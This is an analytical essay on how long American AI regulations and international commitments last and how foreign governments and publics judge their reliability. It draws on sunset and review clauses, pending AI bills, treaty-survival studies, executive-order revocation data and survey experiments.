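The treaty argument applies only partly to domestic AI rules. In Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, a country tolerates its partner's temporary breach because the partner incurs a penalty. If the United States waived a domestic testing requirement for a year, it would owe China nothing. The model predicts that governments will constantly use an escape clause when the penalty is close to zero. Congress could create a domestic penalty, for example by requiring the agency that grants waivers to publish its reasons and defend each waiver in court.

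In her 2001 model, Koremenos also assumes that states lose something when they break an agreement. Otherwise, they would break it whenever they wanted new terms and have less reason to plan an end. An executive order comes close to this case because a president can replace it at will. A sunset clause therefore adds almost no useful flexibility to an executive order, while a scheduled revision is more useful in a statute.

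The other parties to a treaty can press for its renewal when its term ends, as the United States did in 1995. A government that relied on another country's domestic law has no vote on whether to renew it; that decision falls to whoever holds office there when the law expires.

Lawmakers may also struggle to learn whether a safety rule works. If the rule aims to prevent a rare catastrophe, seven years without one are weak evidence that it works. In the 2001 model, evidence this noisy makes planned renegotiation less valuable. Lawmakers would learn more from a rule that produced regular test results and incident reports.

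Rosendorff and Milner's claim that flexibility makes agreements easier to conclude is probably the one that applies best to sunset clauses. Legislators who would reject a permanent AI statute may accept one that lasts seven years, so without a sunset clause there would sometimes be no statute. But if doubters give up little by supporting the bill, its passage is weaker evidence that the legislature is worried about AI.

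### What happens if lawmakers do nothing

A rule with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, while one with a review clause, such as the EU's AI Act, continues unless its opponents win a vote against it. Since 41 of 100 US senators can usually block a bill, 41 supporters can protect a federal statute that has a review clause, but 41 opponents can end one that has a sunset clause by blocking its renewal. Gridlock normally makes statutes durable, but it makes those with sunset clauses more likely to lapse. It can also undermine a newer rule that depends on an older time-limited law, such as the Defense Production Act.

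Suppose an AI rule comes up for a decision twice. If it has a sunset clause and lawmakers renew it 70% of the time, its chance of surviving both decisions is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it has a review clause and lawmakers repeal it 10% of the time, its chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The sunset rule would need a 90% renewal rate to match that.

The chance of losing the rule is therefore 51% with the sunset clause and 19% with the review clause. In the earlier examples, a rival that feared the other side's dominance could accept a risk of at most 10%, and one that shared the danger could accept up to 50%. Neither clause would reassure the first rival. The review clause would reassure the second, but the sunset clause would exceed that rival's limit by one percentage point.

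The sunset clause could look better for two reasons. First, most of its risk falls on known dates, so a rival that needs reassurance for only five years can rely on a seven-year statute almost as much as on a permanent one. Second, the alternative may be a rule that nobody can update. If that rule became so outdated that lawmakers had a 40% chance of repealing it at each of the two decisions, it would have only a 36% chance of surviving both.

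The 70% is a guess, and evidence on treaties can only loosely check it. Koremenos reports that most international agreements are finite and that many of these lead to successors. The United States, for instance, signed four food aid agreements with Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s. Renewal is therefore common, but we can't calculate a rate from such cases. Treaties may also be renewed more often than domestic laws, because a treaty partner that benefits from an agreement can ask for another.

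American lawmakers do try to extend expiring laws. A House draft of June 2026 would keep the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 in force through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). But the extension is part of a much larger AI bill, so lawmakers who support the extension might still vote against the bill.

### What a renewal vote reveals

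A renewal vote shows more about a legislature's current views than the survival of a statute with no end date. Legislators have to take a position on the rule again, and foreign observers can see the margin, the party split and any amendments.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that the current Congress is concerned about AI risk. A concerned Congress would renew an expiring statute 90% of the time and an unconcerned one 40% of the time, which gives the 70% renewal rate used above. If Congress renews the statute, the observer's estimate rises from 60% to 77%. Now suppose the statute has no end date. A concerned Congress would never repeal it and an unconcerned one would repeal it 25% of the time, which matches the 10% repeal rate. If the statute survives, the estimate rises only to 67%.

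If Congress lets the expiring statute lapse, the estimate falls to 20% rather than zero, because even a concerned Congress sometimes fails to pass a renewal. Observers would also learn less from a renewal inside a large spending or defence bill than from a separate vote, since many legislators would be voting for the rest of the package. Observers get this information only because Congress has put the rule at risk.

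### Sunset clauses in American AI bills

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain time limits that would affect developers quite differently.

| Proposal | What would end | When | Effect if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing program | 7 years after enactment | Developers no longer face federal testing |
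| SANDBOX Act | Waivers from federal rules | Each waiver after at most 10 years; the program after 12 | The waived rules apply again |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Ban on state laws targeting AI model development | After 3 years | States can regulate again |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sunset clause does not mention the duty to take part, but that duty would have little effect once the program closed.

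The bill combines this sunset with something like a review clause. The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it at least once a year after that. The sponsors evidently see the program as a way to gather evidence for a lasting law. But Congress could ignore the plans and let the program expire.

In Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), the sunset applies to a relaxation of the rules. Companies could ask to have federal regulations waived or modified for two years at a time, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*. If no one acted, the original regulations would eventually return, so a rival worried about whether America will restrain itself should welcome this sunset. Both Senate bills were still proposals in February 2026, and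 they will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the House draft that would also extend the cybersecurity law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would also write existing federal programs into statute, which would make them harder for a new president to end.

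The three-year limit did not win over the draft's critics. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

A foreign government also can't assume that "sunset" in a bill's title means the bill's own rules will expire. An AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a "Sunset Section 230 Act", which would repeal an existing law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

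### Rules with preset triggers

Lawmakers can also make a rule flexible by stating in advance what the government will do if certain conditions arise. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a rule could inform a rival at little cost. In the paper's model, a challenger wants something that a defender holds, such as territory, but cannot tell whether the defender values it enough to fight. Before the challenger decides whether to attack, the defender can do something visible and costly, such as holding a military exercise.

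Normally the defender learns how resolved it is before it chooses what to spend, so the usual logic of sunk costs applies. In one of the paper's numerical examples, an unresolved defender values the prize at 0.8, and a successful bluff would prevent an attack 40% of the time. The bluff is worth 0.32 to that defender, so a resolved defender has to spend at least that much to be believed.

Now suppose the defender commits to a rule before it knows how resolved it will be. The rule assigns a visible action to each case, and the challenger knows the rule. An unresolved defender can no longer bluff, because it must follow the rule. The two actions only have to look different, so the defender can use the available action that reduces its payoff least, by 0.1 in the same example.

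The defender can save more by reversing the usual meaning of the signal and spending only when it is unresolved, so that inaction becomes the sign of resolve. If the defender is 80% likely to be resolved and the signal requires spending 0.1, it spends 0.02 on average under this rule, compared with 0.08 if it spends only when resolved. In the model, the reversal is optimal whenever the defender is more likely than not to be resolved.

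Tying hands serves the defender better if the penalty for backing down can be made large enough, but committing to a signalling rule is better when the available penalties are too small to prevent bluffing. Sawada and colleagues suggest that states could make such commitments through laws or automated systems. They point to the American DEFCON system, which links threat levels to preset, visible changes in military readiness.

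An AI law could work similarly. Suppose it required a federal laboratory to test every frontier model, and required the government to publicly suspend the release of any model that crossed a set danger level. A rival that trusted the law would learn something about the test results from each suspension and each release. The government would not have to do anything especially expensive to be believed.

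However, the model covers only what a government learns after committing itself. A government that writes an AI law already knows whether it is concerned about AI risk, so a rival still has to judge the decision to adopt the law by what the government gave up to adopt it. The defender in the model also remains free to fight or back down. Similarly, an AI law that only required the government to publish test results would inform a rival without restraining any developer. Because the model is about deterring an attack, its results may not hold for two governments that each want the other to show restraint.

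The rival also has to be able to see the action, which would be hard under the Risk Evaluation Act because its tests would be classified. The Act would ban deployment by developers that refused to take part in the tests, but a bad result would not trigger a ban.

The model also assumes that the government cannot depart from its rule. If a president could suppress a test result or suspend the trigger, an unconcerned government could once again bluff, and a signal that takes little sacrifice to send would no longer be believable. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to future research. It is probably the most important case for AI rules, especially if the trigger is in an executive order.

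## How long rules and agreements last: the statistical record

The survival rates in the examples so far were guesses. Researchers have measured how long several kinds of American commitment last, though not AI rules. The most direct comparison of two legal forms uses international agreements, because a US president can often make the same promise to another country in more than one way.

In American law, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, while an executive agreement does not. Most executive agreements are congressional-executive agreements, which need only an ordinary majority in both chambers. Congress occasionally votes on a finished agreement, as it did on the North American Free Trade Agreement, but presidents far more often rely on a statute that authorised such agreements in advance. Presidents also make a few agreements on their own authority, called sole executive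 agreements. All of these are equally binding under international law.

### Treaties and executive agreements

Scholars have disagreed about which form other countries should trust more. Oona Hathaway argued that treaties are less reliable, because many need a further act of Congress before American courts can enforce them and because presidents can withdraw from them more easily. Lisa Martin argued that treaties are more reliable, because only a president who means to keep a promise would go to the trouble of winning the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Nyarko's 2019 study, *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested these views by measuring how long agreements of each form stay in force.

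The study covers 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. About 5% were treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the annual list of agreements that the State Department considers in force. About 20% dropped off during the period, after an average of 7.3 years.

That average is a poor guide to how long agreements last, because it leaves out the 80% that were still in force when the study ended. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can include them. For each year, it estimates the risk that an agreement will end, based on the agreements that had lasted until then. An agreement that took effect in 2002 and was still in force in 2012 therefore contributes ten years of evidence, even though nobody knows when it will end.

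Nyarko mainly used a standard version called the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement ends at age t, given that it has lasted that long. The baseline risk, h₀(t), can vary with age in any way. The variable x is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, so a negative β means that treaties are less likely to end. Similar terms adjust for the subject of the agreement, the partner country, the president who signed it, whether the government was divided and how much support the president had in the Senate. Treaties lasted longer in every version of the model, and also in a second model designed for records that officials update only once a year.

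A typical agreement in Nyarko's dataset is a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Reagan. An agreement of this kind made in 1982 had a 50% chance of ending by 2012 if it was an executive agreement, and a 15% chance if it was a treaty.

The 50% is probably somewhat too high. A draft of the study also gives probabilities of 40% and 14%, which fit with the figures of 0.50 and 0.15 if those are cumulative hazards, meaning the risks added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H gives a 1 − e^(−H) chance of having ended, so 0.50 gives 39% and 0.15 gives 14%. The gap is still large on this reading, since a treaty's risk of ending in any given year is about 30% of an executive agreement's.

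The State Department's list does not separate the kinds of executive agreement, but short-lived sole executive agreements cannot explain most of the gap between treaties and executive agreements. Earlier counts put sole executive agreements at only 5% to 6% of all agreements, and treaties still lasted substantially longer when Nyarko dropped the shortest-lived 10% of executive agreements, treating them all as sole agreements. Agreements that Congress approved after the negotiations are too rare to matter much. The gap must therefore come mostly from agreements that presidents made under authority Congress had given them in advance. An AI rule that an agency issues under a general statute has a similar basis.

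### Why Nyarko infers commitment

Nyarko concludes that a president who chooses a treaty signals a stronger commitment. Following Martin, Nyarko reasons that the Senate vote is burdensome enough to separate presidents who intend to comply for a long time from those who don't. If this is right, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be wider when the president has little support in the Senate, because getting a treaty approved then takes more effort.

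In the draft's test of this, a treaty's yearly risk of ending was 27% of an executive agreement's when Senate support was low (β = −1.315) and 31% when it was high (β = −1.171). The difference is in the predicted direction but very small, and Nyarko calls the evidence "merely preliminary". The president's party held between 45 and 55 Senate seats when most of the agreements were signed, so treaties needed votes from the other party throughout, and the political effort they required varied little.

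Nyarko also suggests that the choice of a treaty could be informative to other countries even if a treaty took no more effort than an executive agreement. In a summary for general readers, Nyarko compares the treaty to a "pinky promise", which children sometimes treat as more serious than an ordinary promise although nothing enforces either. Once presidents have reserved treaties for their more lasting promises, other countries come to expect this, and later presidents gain by maintaining the distinction.

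A president's sincerity can't fully explain why an agreement lasts 30 years, because other presidents are in office for most of that time. A two-thirds vote in the Senate may matter more as evidence that both parties support the agreement. If so, a foreign government should look at who voted for an AI statute as well as whether it passed.

A treaty is hard to make, but a president can often leave it without asking the Senate again, whereas Congress has to pass a new law to repeal a statute. Nyarko's result is therefore evidence about promises that are hard to make, but a poor test of whether promises last longer when many people have to agree to undo them.

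### What it means for an agreement to end

The online companion to the *American Journal of International Law* published a set of replies to the study. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that the State Department's list gives no reason for an agreement's removal. The United States may have withdrawn, which bears on its reliability. But the other country may have withdrawn, both sides may have replaced the agreement with a newer one, or it may have ended as planned. An agreement can also stay on the list for decades while one side violates it or after everyone has forgotten it.

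Koremenos objects that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many of the executive agreements in the data are food aid deals that the United States designed to be short, so that both sides could adjust the goods and quantities every few years. If two countries cooperate without a break under four such agreements in a row, Nyarko's method counts four endings, while a single treaty covering the same period would add only one.

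Koremenos supports the objection with a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of which involve the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with highly unpredictable matters, such as commodity prices, and far more likely to have a planned end. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small sample. However, Koremenos did not rerun Nyarko's model with planned duration included, so we don't know how much of the gap planned duration explains.

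Swaine reports Nyarko's defence that an expiry date can itself reflect doubts about reliability, because a country that distrusts Washington might insist on a short agreement. Swaine accepts that this may happen but notes that we can't tell how often it does, or which side's reliability was in doubt.

Koremenos adds that a permanent promise can be empty. The United States has ratified several human rights treaties with no end date, and many of them are so vague that they require little change in its behaviour. The coffee agreements, which always had an end date, arguably required a greater departure from normal American policy than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did. A foreign observer who judges AI rules by how long they last could wrongly give more credit to a permanent statute that requires only a short annual statement from companies than to a five-year statute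 that requires them to test their models.

### Does the form cause durability?

These objections raise the more general problem of selection. Presidents don't choose between treaties and executive agreements at random. If they tend to use treaties for promises that would have lasted anyway, treaties will last longer on average even if the legal form itself makes no difference.

A hypothetical example shows how this could produce the whole gap. Suppose countries' long-term promises have a 10% chance of ending within 30 years and their short-term promises have a 60% chance, whatever form they take. Suppose also that presidents put most of their long-term promises into treaties.

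| Form | Long-term promises | Short-term promises | Ended within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% |
| Executive agreement | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% = 40% |

The result is very close to Nyarko's, but turning one of these executive agreements into a treaty would not make it last any longer.

Nyarko's controls remove some of this problem. The model compares agreements on the same subject, with the same country and under the same president, so treaties can't be lasting longer only because they are common in, say, taxation. But two defence agreements with Mexico can still differ greatly, since one might set up permanent cooperation and the other might cover a single exercise. If presidents use a treaty for the permanent one, the controls don't account for that difference.

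Swaine gives several reasons to expect such sorting. Senators may insist on a treaty when they think an agreement is important, and important agreements probably last longer. A president with plenty of support may choose a treaty to stay on good terms with the Senate. An agreement based on authority Congress gave in advance is easy to replace, so negotiators have less reason to make it last. A treaty's durability could then be what Swaine calls a "happy byproduct" of choices officials made for other reasons.

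The president may not be the one who chooses the form of an agreement. Swaine says the Senate forced the change from an executive agreement to a treaty for SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms agreement, which scholars often cite as a case in which Moscow demanded a treaty. Russia did want binding commitments in the later Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, but American senators again insisted on the treaty form. The Philippines wanted both countries' senates to vote on an agreement about US military bases. Washington resisted a vote in the US Senate, and the agreement failed because of the Philippine Senate's role in the process. If the Senate imposed the form, another country can learn little from it about how committed the president is.

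To tell whether an agreement's form affects how long it lasts, researchers would need cases in which the form was chosen for reasons unrelated to how long the agreement was expected to last. Extradition comes close, because lawyers have doubted whether an executive agreement is a sufficient legal basis for handing someone over to another country. This probably explains why 94% of American extradition agreements are treaties, which leaves too few executive agreements for a good comparison.

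Selection matters less to an observer who only wants to predict how long a rule will last. If governments use durable legal forms for policies that would last anyway, the form helps to predict durability even if it doesn't cause it. But a legislature that puts a fragile AI policy into a statute to reassure its rivals makes the policy more durable only if the form itself has an effect. If many governments did this, statutes would also become a worse predictor, because they would no longer distinguish the policies that were going to last anyway.

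### Executive orders

Evidence from domestic policy is useful because no foreign partner can end the commitment. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013. In Thrower's theory, how long an order lasts depends partly on fixed features, such as the conditions under which a president signed it, and partly on later political changes. For example, a president who faces an opposing Congress may write a more moderate order, which later presidents have less reason to revoke.

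As of 2021, presidents had revoked only about 25% of the orders issued since 1937. Many of those revocations had little to do with policy. In 1986, a single Reagan order revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23% of all the revocations in the original data. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive, and they had long since lost their practical effect.

Revocation becomes more likely when the presidency passes to the other party, but even then a new president leaves most orders alone:

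- George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year and amended 8.
- Obama revoked 9 of Bush's orders in 2009 and amended 4.
- Trump revoked 11 of Obama's orders in 2017 and amended 2.

Obama had signed more than 270 orders, so Trump revoked only about 4% of them that year. The earlier worked example used a 90% chance that a new governing party would revoke an AI order. That figure is far too high for an average order, which might rearrange a committee or a pay scale, but it could be reasonable for an order the new president had campaigned against, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. A foreign observer would therefore learn more about an AI order's prospects from the opposition's speeches than from the average survival rate.

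What an order does also affects how long it lasts. Among orders issued between 1937 and 2021, those that immediately moved, released or reassigned government property or staff were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked than others. A change in the president's party mainly raised the risk of revocation for orders whose effects depended on continued enforcement. One reason is that a new president gains less by revoking an order whose results are hard to undo. Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, for example, but many miles of it still stand.

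An order that tells AI companies to report their test results has effects only while officials enforce it, so it belongs to the more fragile group. If an order led the government to publish testing tools, its effects would be harder to reverse, because companies and researchers abroad could go on using the tools even after the order ended.

*Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of the presidency, offers another reason why some orders last. An order can strengthen the groups that benefit from it and soften opposition, which makes it harder for later presidents to reverse. An AI order might create a market for companies that test models, and those companies would then have a reason to lobby for the rule. That support would take time to build, so an order that a successor revokes after a year or two may never gain it.

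All of these datasets end before January 2025, when Trump revoked dozens of orders and memoranda. Thrower, in *Trump's executive orders can make change*, describes that month's orders as aiming to undo much of Biden's legacy. Trump also revoked some much older orders, including Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice. That order had survived eight years of George W. Bush and Trump's first term, so it looks very durable in data ending in 2021. If presidents now revoke orders more readily than they used to, estimates based on historical rates will overstate how long orders last. We will need several more changes of party in the White House to find out.

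There is also little research on how long executive orders last. In a review for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, Thrower says that a recent book by Andrew Rudalevige cites the 2017 article as one of the few studies of the question. Rudalevige wants researchers to examine whether the way officials draft an order affects its survival. An AI order that many agencies helped to write might be harder to abandon than one written by a small group in the White House, but this is still a guess.

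### Federal programmes and major statutes

Congress changes its own laws quite often, though statutes are in theory more durable than executive orders. A 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and elimination, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes changed more often when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. Many ended in 1981, the first year of the Reagan administration.

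In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 34% to 40% of programmes would do so within the decade. Programmes are most vulnerable in this period, so a foreign government should be more cautious about a new AI testing programme than about one that has lasted fifteen years.

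Those figures overstate the danger to a programme's purpose, because a programme that changes may have grown or improved. The same problem affects research on amendments. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied how long major American laws survive without amendment. They argued in 2008 that Congress is more likely to revisit complex laws, whose effects are uncertain when they pass, and divisive laws, which future majorities may want to reopen. An ambitious AI statute would probably be complex and might well be divisive. But Congress could amend it either to cover a new danger or to weaken it, so a foreign observer would have to read each amendment to know its effect.

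A statute can stay in force and still lose important provisions. Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Congress passed in 2010. Some never took effect, and a few disappeared with very little public attention. The remaining law is in several respects much more modest than the one the president signed. Scheffler attributes this partly to trade-offs between passing a law and making it last. The sponsors of an AI statute may face similar trade-offs if they have to delay or soften its strictest duties to win the last few votes.

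### Using the record for AI rules

Comparing these results may not reliably show how durable each legal form is. For agreements, dividing Nyarko's cumulative hazards by 30 gives a rough yearly risk that an agreement will end.

| Commitment | Period | What counts as an ending | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties | Signed 1982–2012 | Removal from the State Department's list | About 0.5% a year |
| Executive agreements | Signed 1982–2012 | Removal from the State Department's list | About 1.7% a year |
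| Executive orders | Issued 1937–2021 | Formal revocation | About 25% revoked by 2021 |
| Federal programmes | Created 1971–2003 | Ending or substantial change | 4–5% a year for the first ten years |

In the table, a programme that Congress created looks less durable than an executive agreement. This is probably mainly because researchers counted changes to programmes as well as endings, while an amended agreement can stay on the State Department's list. The two rates for agreements can be compared with each other, subject to the selection problem, but not with the other rows. No study in the table compares statutes with executive orders on the same subject, which would be the most useful comparison for an observer of American AI policy.

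The programme figures are still a useful starting point. Suppose Congress created an AI testing programme with the average risk of 4% to 5% a year. In the third year, the cumulative chance of losing the programme would pass the 10% limit used earlier for a rival that fears the other side's dominance. It would stay within the 50% limit for a rival that shares the danger for at least the first ten years. Both rivals should raise the estimate if the vote was close or control of Congress seems likely to change, and lower it if most changes to such programmes leave their main duties in place.

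The data are of little use for AI rules that stop working without a formal repeal. A researcher who recorded only formal rescissions would count the AI Diffusion Rule as still in force after the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. They would also count postponed duties as surviving.

All these figures come from the United States, where the presidency changes party often and officials publish most revocations, so they are a poor guide to how long a Chinese ministerial measure or an EU regulation will last.

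## Whether foreign audiences notice: survey experiments

How long American commitments have lasted matters abroad only if foreign officials, or the voters they answer to, consider durability. Survey experiments can test whether they do. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a country, then compare how much each group trusts it. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the descriptions.

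No experiment appears to have varied the legal form of an AI rule and asked people abroad how much they trust it. The closest studies describe political conditions that make reversals more likely, especially growing polarization between the Republican and Democratic parties. The further apart the parties are, the more policy a new president is likely to change.

### British trust in a polarized America

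*The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) reports an October 2018 survey of about 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, for example on gun laws and tax rates. A second group read that Americans increasingly dislike members of the other party and would oppose their child marrying one. A control group read nothing about polarization. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

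Reading about policy disagreement lowered support for joining the United States in future international agreements by 0.18 points, ratings of the United States as a reliable future partner by 0.22, and trust in it to do what is right in international politics by 0.20. These effects are small. By another measure, respondents who read about policy disagreement were 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable partner.

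Ratings of existing commitments did not fall significantly. Belief that the United States would come to Britain's aid fell by 0.13 points, and belief that it keeps its commitments to foreign countries fell by 0.03. Myrick concludes that polarization makes allies more reluctant to enter new partnerships but does not make them expect the United States to break its existing promises.

This contrast is less certain than it sounds because the fall of 0.13 is close to the fall of 0.18 for future agreements, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.17. Polarization may well harm both kinds of trust. Most British respondents in the control group already believed that the United States no longer kept its commitments to foreign countries, although they expected it to defend Britain.

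Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of the six ratings. Myrick infers that Britons worry less about hostility between American parties than about policy swinging from one president to the next. A foreign government with the same worry would discount an AI rule that is easily revoked. However, Myrick did not ask these respondents how long they expected any American policy to last.

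Myrick came closer to that question in a companion survey of 150 British Members of Parliament. Myrick's *Featured Graduate Student Research*, a summary for Stanford's Europe Center, reports that MPs who had read about American polarization were 10 percentage points more likely than the others to be uncertain what US foreign policy would look like in a decade. If the MPs were split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on that gap would be about 16 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

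### Divided government as a check or as dysfunction

Under divided government, the president's party lacks control of at least one chamber of Congress. This makes an existing AI statute harder to repeal, but a president who can't get bills through Congress may rely more on executive orders. So a foreign observer could reasonably see divided government as either good or bad for the durability of AI rules.

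In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) tested reactions to divided government among about 6,000 people in Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. In August 2024, they asked respondents to imagine a scenario set in 2028. The scenario randomly varied the president's party, whether the president was moderate or very partisan, which party controlled Congress and whether the American public was highly polarized. Respondents then said how favourably they viewed the US government in the scenario and how far they trusted its nuclear commitments. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

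| Condition | Favourable view of the US government | Belief that it would prevent a nuclear attack on NATO | Belief that its nuclear protection is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −2.8 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −1.9 | −4.0 |
| Divided government | −8.7 | −1.8 | −4.0 |
| Democratic Congress | +4.1 | −0.9 | +0.2 |

Political conditions changed people's opinion of the government much more than their confidence in its nuclear promises. The president's party made no significant difference to either. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations announced the study's publication in *International Studies Quarterly* (*America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*) and stressed that polarization does this damage whichever party governs. A smaller repeat of the survey in Britain and the United States in June 2025,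 after Trump returned to office, gave broadly similar results.

The smallest effects in the table may be due to chance. The draft reports the 1.8-point effect of divided government on NATO as highly significant but the 1.9-point effect of a partisan president as not significant. This difference arises because Webley-Brown and Sukin calculated uncertainty by grouping respondents by country, a method that tends to be unreliable with only five groups. A simple comparison of two halves of the sample has a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points. By that standard, the effects on the perceived reliability of American protection are unlikely to be due to chance, but the effects of divided government and a partisan president on NATO could be. The results also combine Americans with the four foreign publics, so they don't measure foreign opinion alone.

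Respondents mostly saw divided government as dysfunctional. Some wrote that such a government "would not be able to agree on anything" or would decide slowly in a crisis. They also expected its foreign policy to be slightly less moderate, the opposite of what a working check on the president should produce. One respondent did consider durability, writing that polarization could make allies "worry about future shifts in leadership or partisan reversals".

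These reactions make sense for a nuclear guarantee, which is worthless if Washington can't act quickly. But gridlock helps preserve an AI statute, unless the statute needs renewal or new funding. People who distrust a divided government's promise to defend them might therefore still trust its existing AI statutes, but Webley-Brown and Sukin did not ask about any such policy.

### Chinese opinion and the behaviour of rival governments

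The most important audience for an American AI rule is probably a rival, and rivals may interpret American politics differently than allies do. American officials often warn that polarization emboldens China and other adversaries. Myrick and Wang (2024), in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, tested this claim with an experiment in China and data on how eight rival governments behaved.

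The experiment surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China in March 2022. Half read an illustrated account of American polarization, which Myrick and Wang adapted from articles in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. It covered the parties' policy disagreements, their hostility towards each other, and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The other half read nothing. Both groups then said how assertive China should be towards the United States in the next few years.

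Their answers were almost identical. The account of polarization made no significant difference on Taiwan or the South China Sea, the two issues that respondents considered much more important to China than to the United States. It also did not change how strong, active abroad or assertive towards China they expected the United States to be. Those who read the account were less likely to say that the two American parties agree, so they had taken in its message.

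Respondents rated their confidence in their predictions about American foreign policy from 0 to 100. Average confidence was between 75 and 80 both for those who read about polarization and for those who did not. This is the most relevant result for durability, because if reading about polarization had made respondents expect more reversals, they should have been less sure of their predictions.

This result does not show that Chinese observers ignore reversibility. Both American parties took a hard line on China in 2022, so respondents had little reason to expect a new president to change course. Myrick and Wang warn that their findings might not hold if policy towards China became more partisan. AI regulation was already a partisan issue when Trump campaigned against Biden's order, so an observer could be confident about American policy towards China and still doubt that an AI rule would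 last.

For the second test, Myrick and Wang used a database of political events that software extracts from news reports. Each event has a score from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). They compared how China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Syria and Venezuela treated the United States before and after the Capitol attack on 6 January 2021, and subtracted any change in how the same governments treated other countries. To use invented numbers, if the average score towards the United States fell from 0.5 to −0.5 and the average towards other countries fell from 1.0 to 0.8, the estimated effect of the attack would be −1.0 − (−0.2) = −0.8.

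Rival governments became more hostile to the United States, but the effect was statistically significant only when Myrick and Wang compared the five or ten days before and after the attack, and it disappeared over longer periods. Most of it came from verbal criticism. On 7 January, for example, the database recorded 13 Chinese actions towards the United States, five of which were accusations, criticisms or denunciations. Myrick and Wang also found no increase in hostility towards countries under American protection, such as Taiwan.

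A rival can refrain from aggression without trusting American promises. Caution and distrust often go together, because a government that can't predict its opponent may decide to wait. Myrick and Wang note that polarization could make it harder for the United States to make cooperative agreements with adversaries. Their results are good evidence against the fear that a divided America invites attack, at least in the short term, but they provide little evidence about whether China would restrain its AI developers in response to an American rule.

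### What a broken promise costs

If people abroad punish a country for breaking its word, the prospect of that punishment can deter its government from doing so. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested for this penalty with a scenario about China and Japan. The 1,515 respondents were American adults, so they were a foreign audience for both China, a rival, and Japan, an ally.

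Respondents read that one of the two countries had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. The buildup was the same for both groups, so any difference between them came from the broken promise. All respondents then said how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

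Learning of the broken promise reduced the share of respondents who would probably believe China by 18 percentage points. For Japan the fall was 5 points and not quite statistically significant, although the decline was significant on a finer four-point scale. If this pattern also holds in the other direction, which nobody seems to have tested, the Chinese public would judge an American reversal more harshly than the British public would.

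The penalty was also narrow. Takei asked whether respondents supported the country's change of policy, whether they would work with its government, and whether they trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results were significant, and China did not lose more than Japan on any of these measures. Respondents who doubted a country's word were still willing to cooperate with it on shared problems. This is somewhat encouraging for AI because a government might work with an unreliable partner to prevent accidents that threaten both.

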